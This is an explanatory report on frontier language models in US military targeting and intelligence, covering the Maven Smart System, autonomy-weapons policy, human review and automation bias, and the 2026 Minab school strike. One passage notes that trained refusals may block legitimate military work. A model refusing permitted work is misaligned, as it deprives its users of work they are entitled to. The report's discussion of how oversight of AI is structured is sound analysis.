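# Frontier AI in military and intelligence systems: uses, limits and oversight

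## What frontier models do for armed forces and intelligence agencies, and which rules already apply

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. It is usually built by a private company. Armed forces and intelligence agencies, above all in the United States, now run such models on classified networks. Their staff use them to summarise intelligence, plan operations, help choose targets, look for software flaws and write ordinary office documents. These companies sell much the same technology to schools, law firms and the public, so governments that use it depend on a product whose behaviour a private supplier has largely shaped.

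Most frontier models are language models. A language model learns from large amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, if it has access to tools, take actions. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, with little instruction along the way. An analyst might ask an agent to find every mention of a ship in a year of reports, and it would run the searches, open the files and draft a table before anyone looked at the result. A decision-support system is software that gathers information and recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person. The term describes the software's role rather than its technology, so a ranked list of targets is decision support whether a language model or a simple formula produced it.

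Military AI predates frontier models. The US Department of Defense (which the executive branch has called the Department of War since September 2025) began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone video. An image-recognition model of that kind outputs a label with a score, so testers can show it thousands of labelled pictures and count the mistakes. A language model takes any request in plain words and replies in free text, so no set of test questions can cover everything it might be asked. Its false answers can also read as smoothly as true ones.

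*Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a related problem. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. Engineers can look for such faults in conventional software by tracing its rules. A neural network has no such rules, because its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, sometimes trillions of them. Image recognition also runs on neural networks, so it has the same problem, but general-purpose models perform a far wider range of tasks.

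### From the supplier to the user

Several parties handle a model before an officer or analyst sees its output. A company trains a commercial model. For government customers it may prepare a variant, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, that handles classified material more readily. A copy then goes into a secure cloud, meaning data centres that a contractor such as Amazon runs for the government apart from the public internet. An application connects the model to the agency's databases, controls which documents it receives and displays its answers.

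*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. The US software company Palantir makes it, Amazon Web Services hosts it, and outside models plug into it. According to press reports, Claude was one of those models during the US air campaign against Iran in 2026. An officer using Maven therefore relies on at least three companies, and a mistake could come from any of them or from the military's own data.

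The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person checks a model's output before anyone acts on it. Its weakness is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The risk extends well beyond targeting. *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, raises it about analysts whose software drafts situation reports and finds links across separate collections of data.

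| Area | What the software does | What people do with the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeting | Combines sensor and intelligence data, flags and ranks possible targets, estimates civilian harm | Approve or reject a strike |
| Intelligence | Translates and summarises reports and intercepts, links names and events, drafts assessments | Check, correct and pass on |
| Planning and training | Drafts and compares courses of action, generates exercise scenarios | Choose a plan, train staff |
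| Cyber | Searches code for flaws, helps to defend networks | Repair the flaw or exploit it |
| Logistics | Forecasts breakdowns, schedules fuel and ammunition | Order parts, move supplies |
| Office work | Drafts memos, searches regulations, writes code | Edit and sign |

Frontier models do only part of this work. Much of logistics relies on predictive AI, which forecasts, for example, when an engine will fail. Language models are generative AI, which produces new text or images. The US Defense Logistics Agency alone has more than 200 use cases and 55 models at various stages, according to RUSI. RUSI's researchers think the attention to targeting has displaced questions about other uses.

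Agencies also limit what a model can access and do. According to CNAS, analysis tools have limited access to data, planning tools have no authority to carry out plans, and cyber tools run in closed test environments under human supervision. As models improve, wider access would make them more useful, and CNAS expects pressure to relax the restrictions to grow.

### Three places to put a limit

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests. The model keeps this training even on a network the developer cannot see, and the customer of a closed commercial model usually cannot remove it alone. But nobody can check a trained rule by reading the model's parameters, and the model may refuse legitimate work while allowing something the developer meant to stop. Military use makes such training harder. Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as CNAS points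 out, whereas military staff need a model that withholds information from people without clearance, helps deceive an enemy and supports the use of force when someone with authority has ordered it. Refusal training gives a developer almost no control over an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, because any user with the skill can retrain it.

Filters are separate software that reads requests and answers and can block them, record them or alert someone. Whoever runs the servers controls the filter. On a commercial service, that is normally the supplier or its cloud partner, and the supplier's staff can investigate suspicious use. On a classified network, the government decides what leaves the system. The supplier learns only what the contract and its employees' security clearances allow, so it may never find out that a filter blocked a request.

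Contract terms are the third kind of limit. A supplier may prohibit some uses of its model in a usage policy. The government may insist instead on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for anything the law allows. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, recounts how the Pentagon took that position in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic and resisted added restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

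A contract can't prevent a breach by itself, because the supplier has to find out about the breach before it can object. If a clause refers to existing policy without fixing the version that applies, the limit may also change when the government rewrites the policy. Under "any lawful use" terms, much therefore depends on the law and the Pentagon's own rules.

### The law of armed conflict

Three duties in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions matter most for the cases that follow. Distinction requires armed forces to aim attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality rules out an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The duty of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods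 that reduce civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

These duties bind people and states, whatever software they use. A model's confidence score has no legal standing. It is one piece of information for a commander, whom the law judges on what was reasonably available at the time. That standard can excuse an officer who relied in good faith on a recommendation that later proved wrong, but it can also condemn one who had the time and means to check and did not. How much checking the law requires depends largely on what is "feasible". If software lets a force find targets ten times faster, one can argue that it also makes better checks feasible, or that the tempo leaves people no time to make them. RUSI is firm that automation removes nobody's accountability,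 and that if software estimates proportionality, senior officials must know how accurate it is.

Article 36 of the same Protocol also requires its parties to determine, before they use a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States does this as a matter of its own policy. Lawyers disagree on whether software that only gives advice counts as a "means or method of warfare". Even where it does, a review examines a particular version, and a supplier may replace a language model several times a year. Civilian AI laws add little, since several exempt military use, and surveillance law covers the collection of data about people rather than attacks.

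### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The version discussed here is the January 2023 revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It chiefly requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

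An autonomous weapon system is defined as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". It is still autonomous if an operator can monitor and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not, so an operator cannot "select" every tank of one model and leave the weapon to find them. Semi-autonomous weapons are commonly said to have a human "in the loop", autonomous weapons that an operator supervises to have a human "on the loop", and other autonomous weapons to have a human "out of the loop".

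The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Many people mistake it for a ban, but an official who took part in the 2023 revision explained in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, that it neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires units in the field to keep a human in the loop when they use force. The review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, or non-lethal systems that apply non-kinetic force to equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Congress addressed notification of such waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, listed in the legislative database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

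Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. Four years later, officials would not name any weapon under review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

Suppose software reads intelligence reports and proposes forty targets, and an officer approves each one before an aircraft drops a guided bomb. The Department of Defense directive would not require senior review of this software under either possible classification. If the software is not a weapon system, the directive does not apply, because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". If it is part of a weapon system, it counts as semi-autonomous, because that definition includes software that cues potential targets to operators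 or ranks selected ones, provided the operator keeps control over the choice. The general duties of testing, training and legal review would still apply in that case. The semi-autonomous classification depends on the officer making a real choice, but the senior review that would examine this never takes place. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises this arrangement. The paper argues that the definition is based on function, but officials still read it as a description of drones and munitions, while the lethal choice moves into the software that assigns their targets. It proposes that the definition cover any agent, in a munition or in command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover fully automated command software, but not obviously the case of the officer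 with forty proposals, because a human still intervenes in every strike. The paper also proposes that the directive cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, a much wider test that could include a tool that only summarises reports. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to redesigning them, though he too sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap.

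### What replaced the 2024 memorandum

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, which pressed agencies to adopt frontier models. An accompanying framework prohibited some uses, such as removing humans from decisions on nuclear weapons, and required risk assessment and human oversight for other high-stakes uses.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded and replaced the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the old memorandum burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The new one orders agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers without delay, holds commanders and agency heads accountable at every level, and bars unlawful surveillance. The Electronic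 Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

Judging by the public text, the critics are right that general prohibitions have replaced specific ones. NSPM-11 has no list of forbidden military uses like the one in the 2024 framework. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, so some of the replacement rules will be secret.

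The memorandum is also relevant to all three kinds of limit. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A filter that a supplier could tighten remotely seems incompatible with this requirement. Refusals trained into a model before purchase are a harder case, which the memorandum does not address. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act contrary to the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

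Directive 3000.09 survived the change, but Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. In March, Human Rights Watch argued in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a January Pentagon AI memo had "apparently" dropped the directive's main safeguard, the requirement for human judgment. The directive still stood in June, when Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary. Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite might compress testing or curtail commanders' ability to exercise judgment. He also asked how the new version would guard against the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, as Vincent reported in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

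The deadline was 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current. A bill that a Senate committee approved in 2026 would, if Congress passed it, write parts of that wording into law whatever the Pentagon does, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment" for the first time by requiring human supervision, a means to stop an engagement, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

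## The Maven Smart System: language models in the choice of targets

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, shows data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports on one map. Its users can take a target from first sighting to strike order without switching to another program. The system grew out of Project Maven, and people often use "Maven" for both. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* uses "Maven" for the wider Pentagon programme, which also produces image-recognition models, and "Maven Smart System" for the platform that displays those models' results.

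The project began because the military had far more drone video than people to watch it. Google was an early contractor but left in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over. From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes 90-day cycles in which companies changed the software and soldiers tested it, first in simulations and eventually with live fire at practice targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the first test did not go well, but that by 2022 the corps relied on the platform for targeting. Language models arrived only in late 2024, when Palantir brought Claude onto classified networks.

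Use has grown quickly since. The platform had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026. By September it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October. In March the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, had ordered officials to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget.

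### One target, step by step

Most of what outsiders know about the workflow comes from Pentagon and Palantir demonstrations, Palantir documents that CSIS read, and interviews with current and former officials. Demonstrations show what the software can do, but not how a particular unit used it in Iran. That limit applies to the following example, in which a missile launcher appears in drone video.

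Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through Maven in 2024, according to journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS. Conventional software collects this data and lines it up on the map. Intelligence staff also maintain a database of thousands of possible targets and "no-strike" lists of places such as schools, according to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026).

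**Detection.** A computer-vision model finds the launcher in the video and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst can then confirm or correct the label. Claude does not do the detection, according to Forecast International and the historian Kevin Baker's essay *Kill Chain* (2026).

A detection can have serious consequences even when no language model is involved. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men in the vehicle died and a third lost an arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim of harm. Shabibi (2026) describes the case in *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties.

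**Nomination.** According to *Kill Chain*, an operator needs three clicks to turn a point on the map into a formal detection and send it into the targeting process. The screen can look like a project-management board, with each target moving from column to column. In this documented version a person nominates the target, but anonymous sources have told reporters that in Iran the software proposed targets itself.

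**Ranking.** Commanders have to rank targets because they never have enough aircraft and munitions to strike them all at once. In an air campaign, staff compile a prioritised list from targets that several commands nominate. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officers can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. It isn't public how much of the ranking Claude does and how much other software does.

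**Choice of weapon.** A recommendation algorithm compares the units that could strike the launcher. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, it weighs time to strike, distance and fuel, and the user selects from ranked options. Traditionally, a specialist called a weaponeer decides which munition will have the intended effect. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to make that decision reliably, although they can gather information about available weapons and crews in one place.

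In the legal check, a military lawyer advises the commander on the proposed strike, and the commander decides. Software has long estimated blast effects and likely civilian harm for this check. Neither CSIS nor Forecast International describes the use of a language model in this step.

According to *Kill Chain*, the platform either sends the finished package to an officer for approval or moves it on to execution, depending on who is using it. In the second case, a person may still approve the strike, since the user may have the authority to order it.

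**Strike.** For artillery, the platform can send the target and the order to fire straight to the Army's fire-control system once a person has approved them. Air strikes take longer to arrange because planners have to match each target with a weapon, an aircraft, a crew, a refuelling tanker and often an escort. The standard cycle for doing so lasts 72 hours. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco searched open sources and found no AI system that manages this whole cycle.

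To assess damage after a strike, analysts watch the site through drones and satellites and judge whether to strike again. Klare says the combined system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco agree that Maven already supports damage assessment, but they say only that language models and agents could make it faster.

### The dispute over Claude's part

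The strongest claims about the language model's role come from the *Washington Post*. The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) reprinted part of the Post's report, in which three people familiar with the system said that Maven was helping to provide and prioritise targets in real time. Two of them said that most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day. The Post's most specific claim, quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2026), is that during planning before the war Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

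According to Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* similarly reported that Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. An unnamed official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of Maven until 2026, told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

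*Kill Chain* takes nearly the opposite view. Baker argues that Maven's important parts are computer vision and sensor fusion, which are years older than Claude. He says no language model detects targets, fuses sensor data or matches weapons to targets. Palantir added the language model as a layer that summarises documents and answers questions in ordinary English. He thinks public argument about Claude drew attention away from Palantir's platform and from the officials who chose to speed up targeting. Forecast International similarly describes Claude as an interface that coordinates other modules, and expects Maven could run without it if operators did more steps by hand, but admits that its picture of Maven's structure is partly speculative.

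These accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the *Post* credits Maven and Claude together without saying which produced the coordinates or the ranking. Suppose an officer types a request for every air-defence site within range of a planned flight path, most dangerous first. The language model might only translate the request into a database search, with older software ranking the results. Or the model might rank the sites itself, based on intelligence reports. In both cases the officer would see a ranked list of targets from "Maven, powered by Claude".

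Palantir's material suggests that language models can do more than search. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's data, and Maven Logic lets users build language-model functions without writing code. CSIS describes a Palantir blog post from March 2026 in which an agent took detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models could absorb thousands of detections, find patterns over time and help develop courses of action.

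Baker is probably right that Maven could find and strike targets without a language model, but his description of the model as a layer for summaries and questions looks too narrow. If units can build their own functions, Claude's role may have varied from little more than search in one headquarters to shaping target lists in another. Even a summary can affect a strike, for instance by leaving out the only report that a building has changed hands. The public evidence does not show how many of the targets in Iran a language model helped to select. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude with other companies' models, which could change the role language models play in targeting.

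### The pace of the war and the claims for speed

The air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Pentagon officials said that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Times (2026). Central Command (CENTCOM) counted more than 1,250 in the first 48 hours (WDEF, *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and about 6,000 in the first 13 days (CENTCOM, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). The U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026) gives a total of more than 13,000 after 38 days.

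| Period from the start of the war | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| 48 hours | More than 1,250 | About 625 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

The first day was therefore exceptional. On these counts, US forces struck only about 250 further targets on the second day.

Officials give Maven much of the credit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that it had helped the military strike the 13,000 targets, as Harper reported. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, but gives no calculation. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in place, how strong the enemy's air defences are and how much staff had planned in advance. None of the published totals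 separates Maven's contribution from these other factors.

The best-known staffing figure comes from Probasco, who reported in 2024 that a cell of roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps had matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps achieved this hundredfold reduction in staff in exercises, against practice targets. The published comparison covers efficiency and includes no count of wrongly identified targets. The corps also worked mainly on artillery and missile fire, which is much simpler to arrange than the air missions that made up a large part of the Iran campaign.

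Some of the saving is still plausible. Stanley says that staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent about 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Software that assembles the data could save a great deal of work without making any judgement about a target.

Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. *Kill Chain* calculates that this would allow 3.6 seconds per decision, or 72 seconds if a 20-person cell divided the decisions among its members. The 1,000 targets on the first day in Iran were spread over 24 hours, so the pace of strikes was about a twenty-fourth of that goal.

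### How much time reviewers had

The pace of the first day worried critics, since 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds. If, for illustration, ten teams had worked in parallel around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. In that time a team might compare two satellite images and read a summary, but it could hardly re-examine the intelligence behind the target. With 50 teams, each would have had 72 minutes per target. At the average pace of the whole campaign, ten teams would have had about 42 minutes each.

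However, the calculation assumes that officers reviewed each target on the day they struck it, which they almost certainly did not do for much of the opening attack. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the attack followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning" against this set of targets. Because a headquarters or a missile factory does not move, analysts can study it, lawyers can assess it and planners can choose a weapon long before a president orders the attack.

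Military planners call such targets deliberate. Dynamic targets are ones they did not anticipate in time for the regular planning cycle, and Caine said they appear once aircraft are already in the air. Of the 13,000 targets, 4,000 were dynamic, or about 105 a day. Ten teams sharing these evenly would have had more than two hours for each. That average is also misleading, because dynamic targets come in bursts and may move away within minutes. The time available to review a launcher that is about to fire depends on how soon it will fire, not on the number of teams.

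Early preparation brings a different risk, that the information goes out of date. The school in Minab, which US forces hit on the first morning, appears to have been on a target list because of old data. A target that analysts examined for weeks in 2020 may still need another check in 2026, and if thousands of old files become active at once, that final check can be as rushed as the simple calculation suggests. The date when a target was last verified therefore matters at least as much as the time spent reviewing it just before approval.

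Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staffs have kept air-target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different versions at different commands. If one command moves a building to the no-strike list and another is using last week's file, the second may still attack it. Software that gave every command the same current list would prevent that error, but a false entry would also reach every user at once.

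### Automation bias and the final approval

Experiments on automation bias began long before language models. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students watch gauges and respond to events in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and others worked from the gauges alone. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their training and accurate gauges contradicted it.

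In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) used a task closer to a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. This suggests that a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse.

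The participants in these studies were students and members of the public, who risked nothing by being wrong. Trained officers have more experience and are legally responsible for the result, so they may check more carefully, but they also face time pressure, fatigue and an enemy. Neither study used a language model, whose written explanations might make a weak recommendation more persuasive. The error rates therefore cannot be applied to Maven, but the studies still give reason to doubt that having a person in the process guarantees an independent check.

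Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a version of the problem that fits Maven well. Because the platform combines so many sources, officers may assume that it has already compared them and stop doing so themselves. They also warn that image classifiers can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and recommend better interfaces, operator certification and continuous testing.

The military replies that people approve every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. He repeated at a Pentagon briefing in April that people were always in the loop, according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reported that commanders distinguish between AI that supports the process and AI that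 controls it. If Cukor's percentages are even roughly right, commanders also have a good argument that Maven improves human judgement, because analysts who no longer copy data between screens have more time to think about it.

That argument depends on whether commanders use the time they save to check each target more carefully or to strike more targets. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour favours striking more. Cooper's assurance that a person approves targets, which few critics dispute, does not show how often that person rejects a proposal. If officers accepted 999 of every 1,000 recommendations, the recommendations could be excellent or the review could be a formality. An outsider would need the rejection rate and a later check of the accepted targets to know which. RUSI concluded that the degree of human oversight over AI functions in Iran remains unclear.

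Human review also failed before AI was used in targeting. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because analysts had worked out the wrong location from outdated maps. *Kill Chain*, drawing on the work of Jon Lindsay, a former Navy intelligence officer, recounts that several reviews missed the mistake because each relied on the one before. On the night of the strike, an analyst phoned headquarters with doubts but could not explain them well enough to stop it.

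Slower review may have made air strikes safer in Iraq in 2003. A study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe, which *Kill Chain* also cites, found that British officers who led shifts in the air operations centre reconsidered risks more methodically than their American colleagues. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant civilian damage. They also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so the slower pace may not have been the cause.

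There is even less evidence about Maven's own effect on civilians. Shabibi examined its early use in Somalia, where the military introduced it in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven's algorithms, so outside researchers cannot compare strikes made with the software to those made without it.

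## The strike on the school in Minab: how the error arose and who answers for it

The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran near the Strait of Hormuz, is by far the best publicly documented of the Iran campaign. Missiles destroyed the school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary US military investigation had found the United States at fault. US forces were attacking a neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, and officers had set the coordinates from outdated data.

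The US government has not publicly accepted this. President Trump first blamed Iran, then conceded in July that an American mistake was possible but doubted that anyone could ever establish what happened. The physical evidence points to an American missile. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that a military analyst identified the weapon in a video from the area as a Tomahawk, which neither Israel nor Iran has. A map the Pentagon presented on 4 March also marked a strike at Minab's location.

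### The strike and its victims

The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives the fullest account of the morning. Staff at the school heard that bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 and called parents to pick up their children. One father picked up his son, set off for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. The attack hit at least five buildings in the walled compound that the school shared with the base.

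It is unclear how many missiles hit the school itself. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes three impacts, the second of them on a prayer room where the principal had gathered the surviving pupils. The Associated Press could not verify how many there were. The number matters legally because, if there was time between impacts, someone might have been able to stop the later missiles.

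Counts of the dead also differ. Airwars identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 students. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people were killed, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media as reporting that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, which adds up to at least 182 people. That figure may rest on a misunderstanding, since the Associated Press describes 168 as state media's count of all the dead. Airwars' range has the best support because it starts from victims identified by name.

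### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to the base. Its owners fenced it off, opened separate entrances, painted the walls in bright colours and marked out a sports field between 2013 and 2016, but the official US record of the site did not change.

| Date | At the site | In US military systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The building stands inside the base | The record treats it as military |
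| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance are visible from space | No correction |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the change in a separate tool |
| December 2025 | Satellite images show dozens of children in the yard | The record is more than ten years old |
| 28 February 2026 | The school is in session | Central Command uses the record to set coordinates |

The record came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. Its main target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies on people to type in changes. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst's tool had no link to the official database, so the 2019 note never reached commanders. Analysts later reviewed the building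 several times without correcting its entry.

According to The Decoder, the targeting staff used imagery that was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The fence had been there since at least 2016. If both dates are right, old imagery can't be the whole explanation, because the staff had a picture that showed the separation and still kept the older label. Newer imagery would have helped only if someone had also checked what the building was.

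In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that automatic messages in the database had warned officers that the intelligence on some Iranian targets was years old and needed checking. Only a senior officer could add such a target to a strike list, and senior commanders did so to save time. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of the report by the Turkish outlet Harici, adds that analysts had thousands of records to update before the war. They began with moving targets and sites that threatened US forces, left fixed sites such as the Minab base for later, and ran out of time.

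US procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which specialists check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

### What is known about the role of AI

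Many critics immediately suspected AI, because the strike came just as the public learned that the military was using Claude. But Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said the base was almost certainly a deliberate target, from a list that people had compiled over decades. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets.

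The dates support part of their argument. The false label was already years old when Claude reached classified networks in late 2024, so no language model created it. Officials told reporters that an AI mapping tool was unlikely to have caused the error, although investigators were examining that possibility. No public evidence shows that Claude handled the Minab record or proposed the school as a target.

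However, Pentagon investigators reportedly found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and "an overreliance on AI" had contributed to the attack. Their findings are unpublished, and this account comes from *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg story of 15 October for Antiwar.com, a site that opposes US military intervention.

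That phrase does not specify which tool the staff relied on or what they expected it to do. They might have assumed that Maven had already compared the record with other sources, which would be a clear case of automation bias, or they might have trusted a ranking or an image-recognition result. In any of these cases people failed to check, so the finding is consistent with the former officials' view that humans were to blame. If the account is accurate, though, AI played some part in the strike.

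### Why speed spreads an old error, and how software might catch one

Once a record labels a school as a naval building, later checks tend to repeat the mistake. Officers expect few or no civilians in the building, so they estimate little civilian harm and the strike looks proportionate. A military lawyer who reads the same file sees a lawful target. Just Security concludes that a legal review based on the DIA's data would not have exposed the error. It adds that if a system such as Maven imported the label without verifying it, the system may have given the old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

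Adding reviewers helps much more when they work from different sources. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of errors. If their sources are independent, all three would miss the same error less than 1% of the time. If they all read the same false record, the second and third would add very little. The number of mistakes also grows with the pace of strikes. If 1% of records were wrong and there were no effective check, a force that strikes 100 targets a day would make about one such mistake a day, and a force that strikes 1,000 would make about ten.

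More software might well have saved the school. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that a program could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and refer any conflict to a person. Albergotti makes a similar point about satellite images. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers would normally request a computer comparison of old and new images only if they had already noticed something odd. A program could compare the images for every target automatically, without relying on a tired reviewer to notice a problem first.

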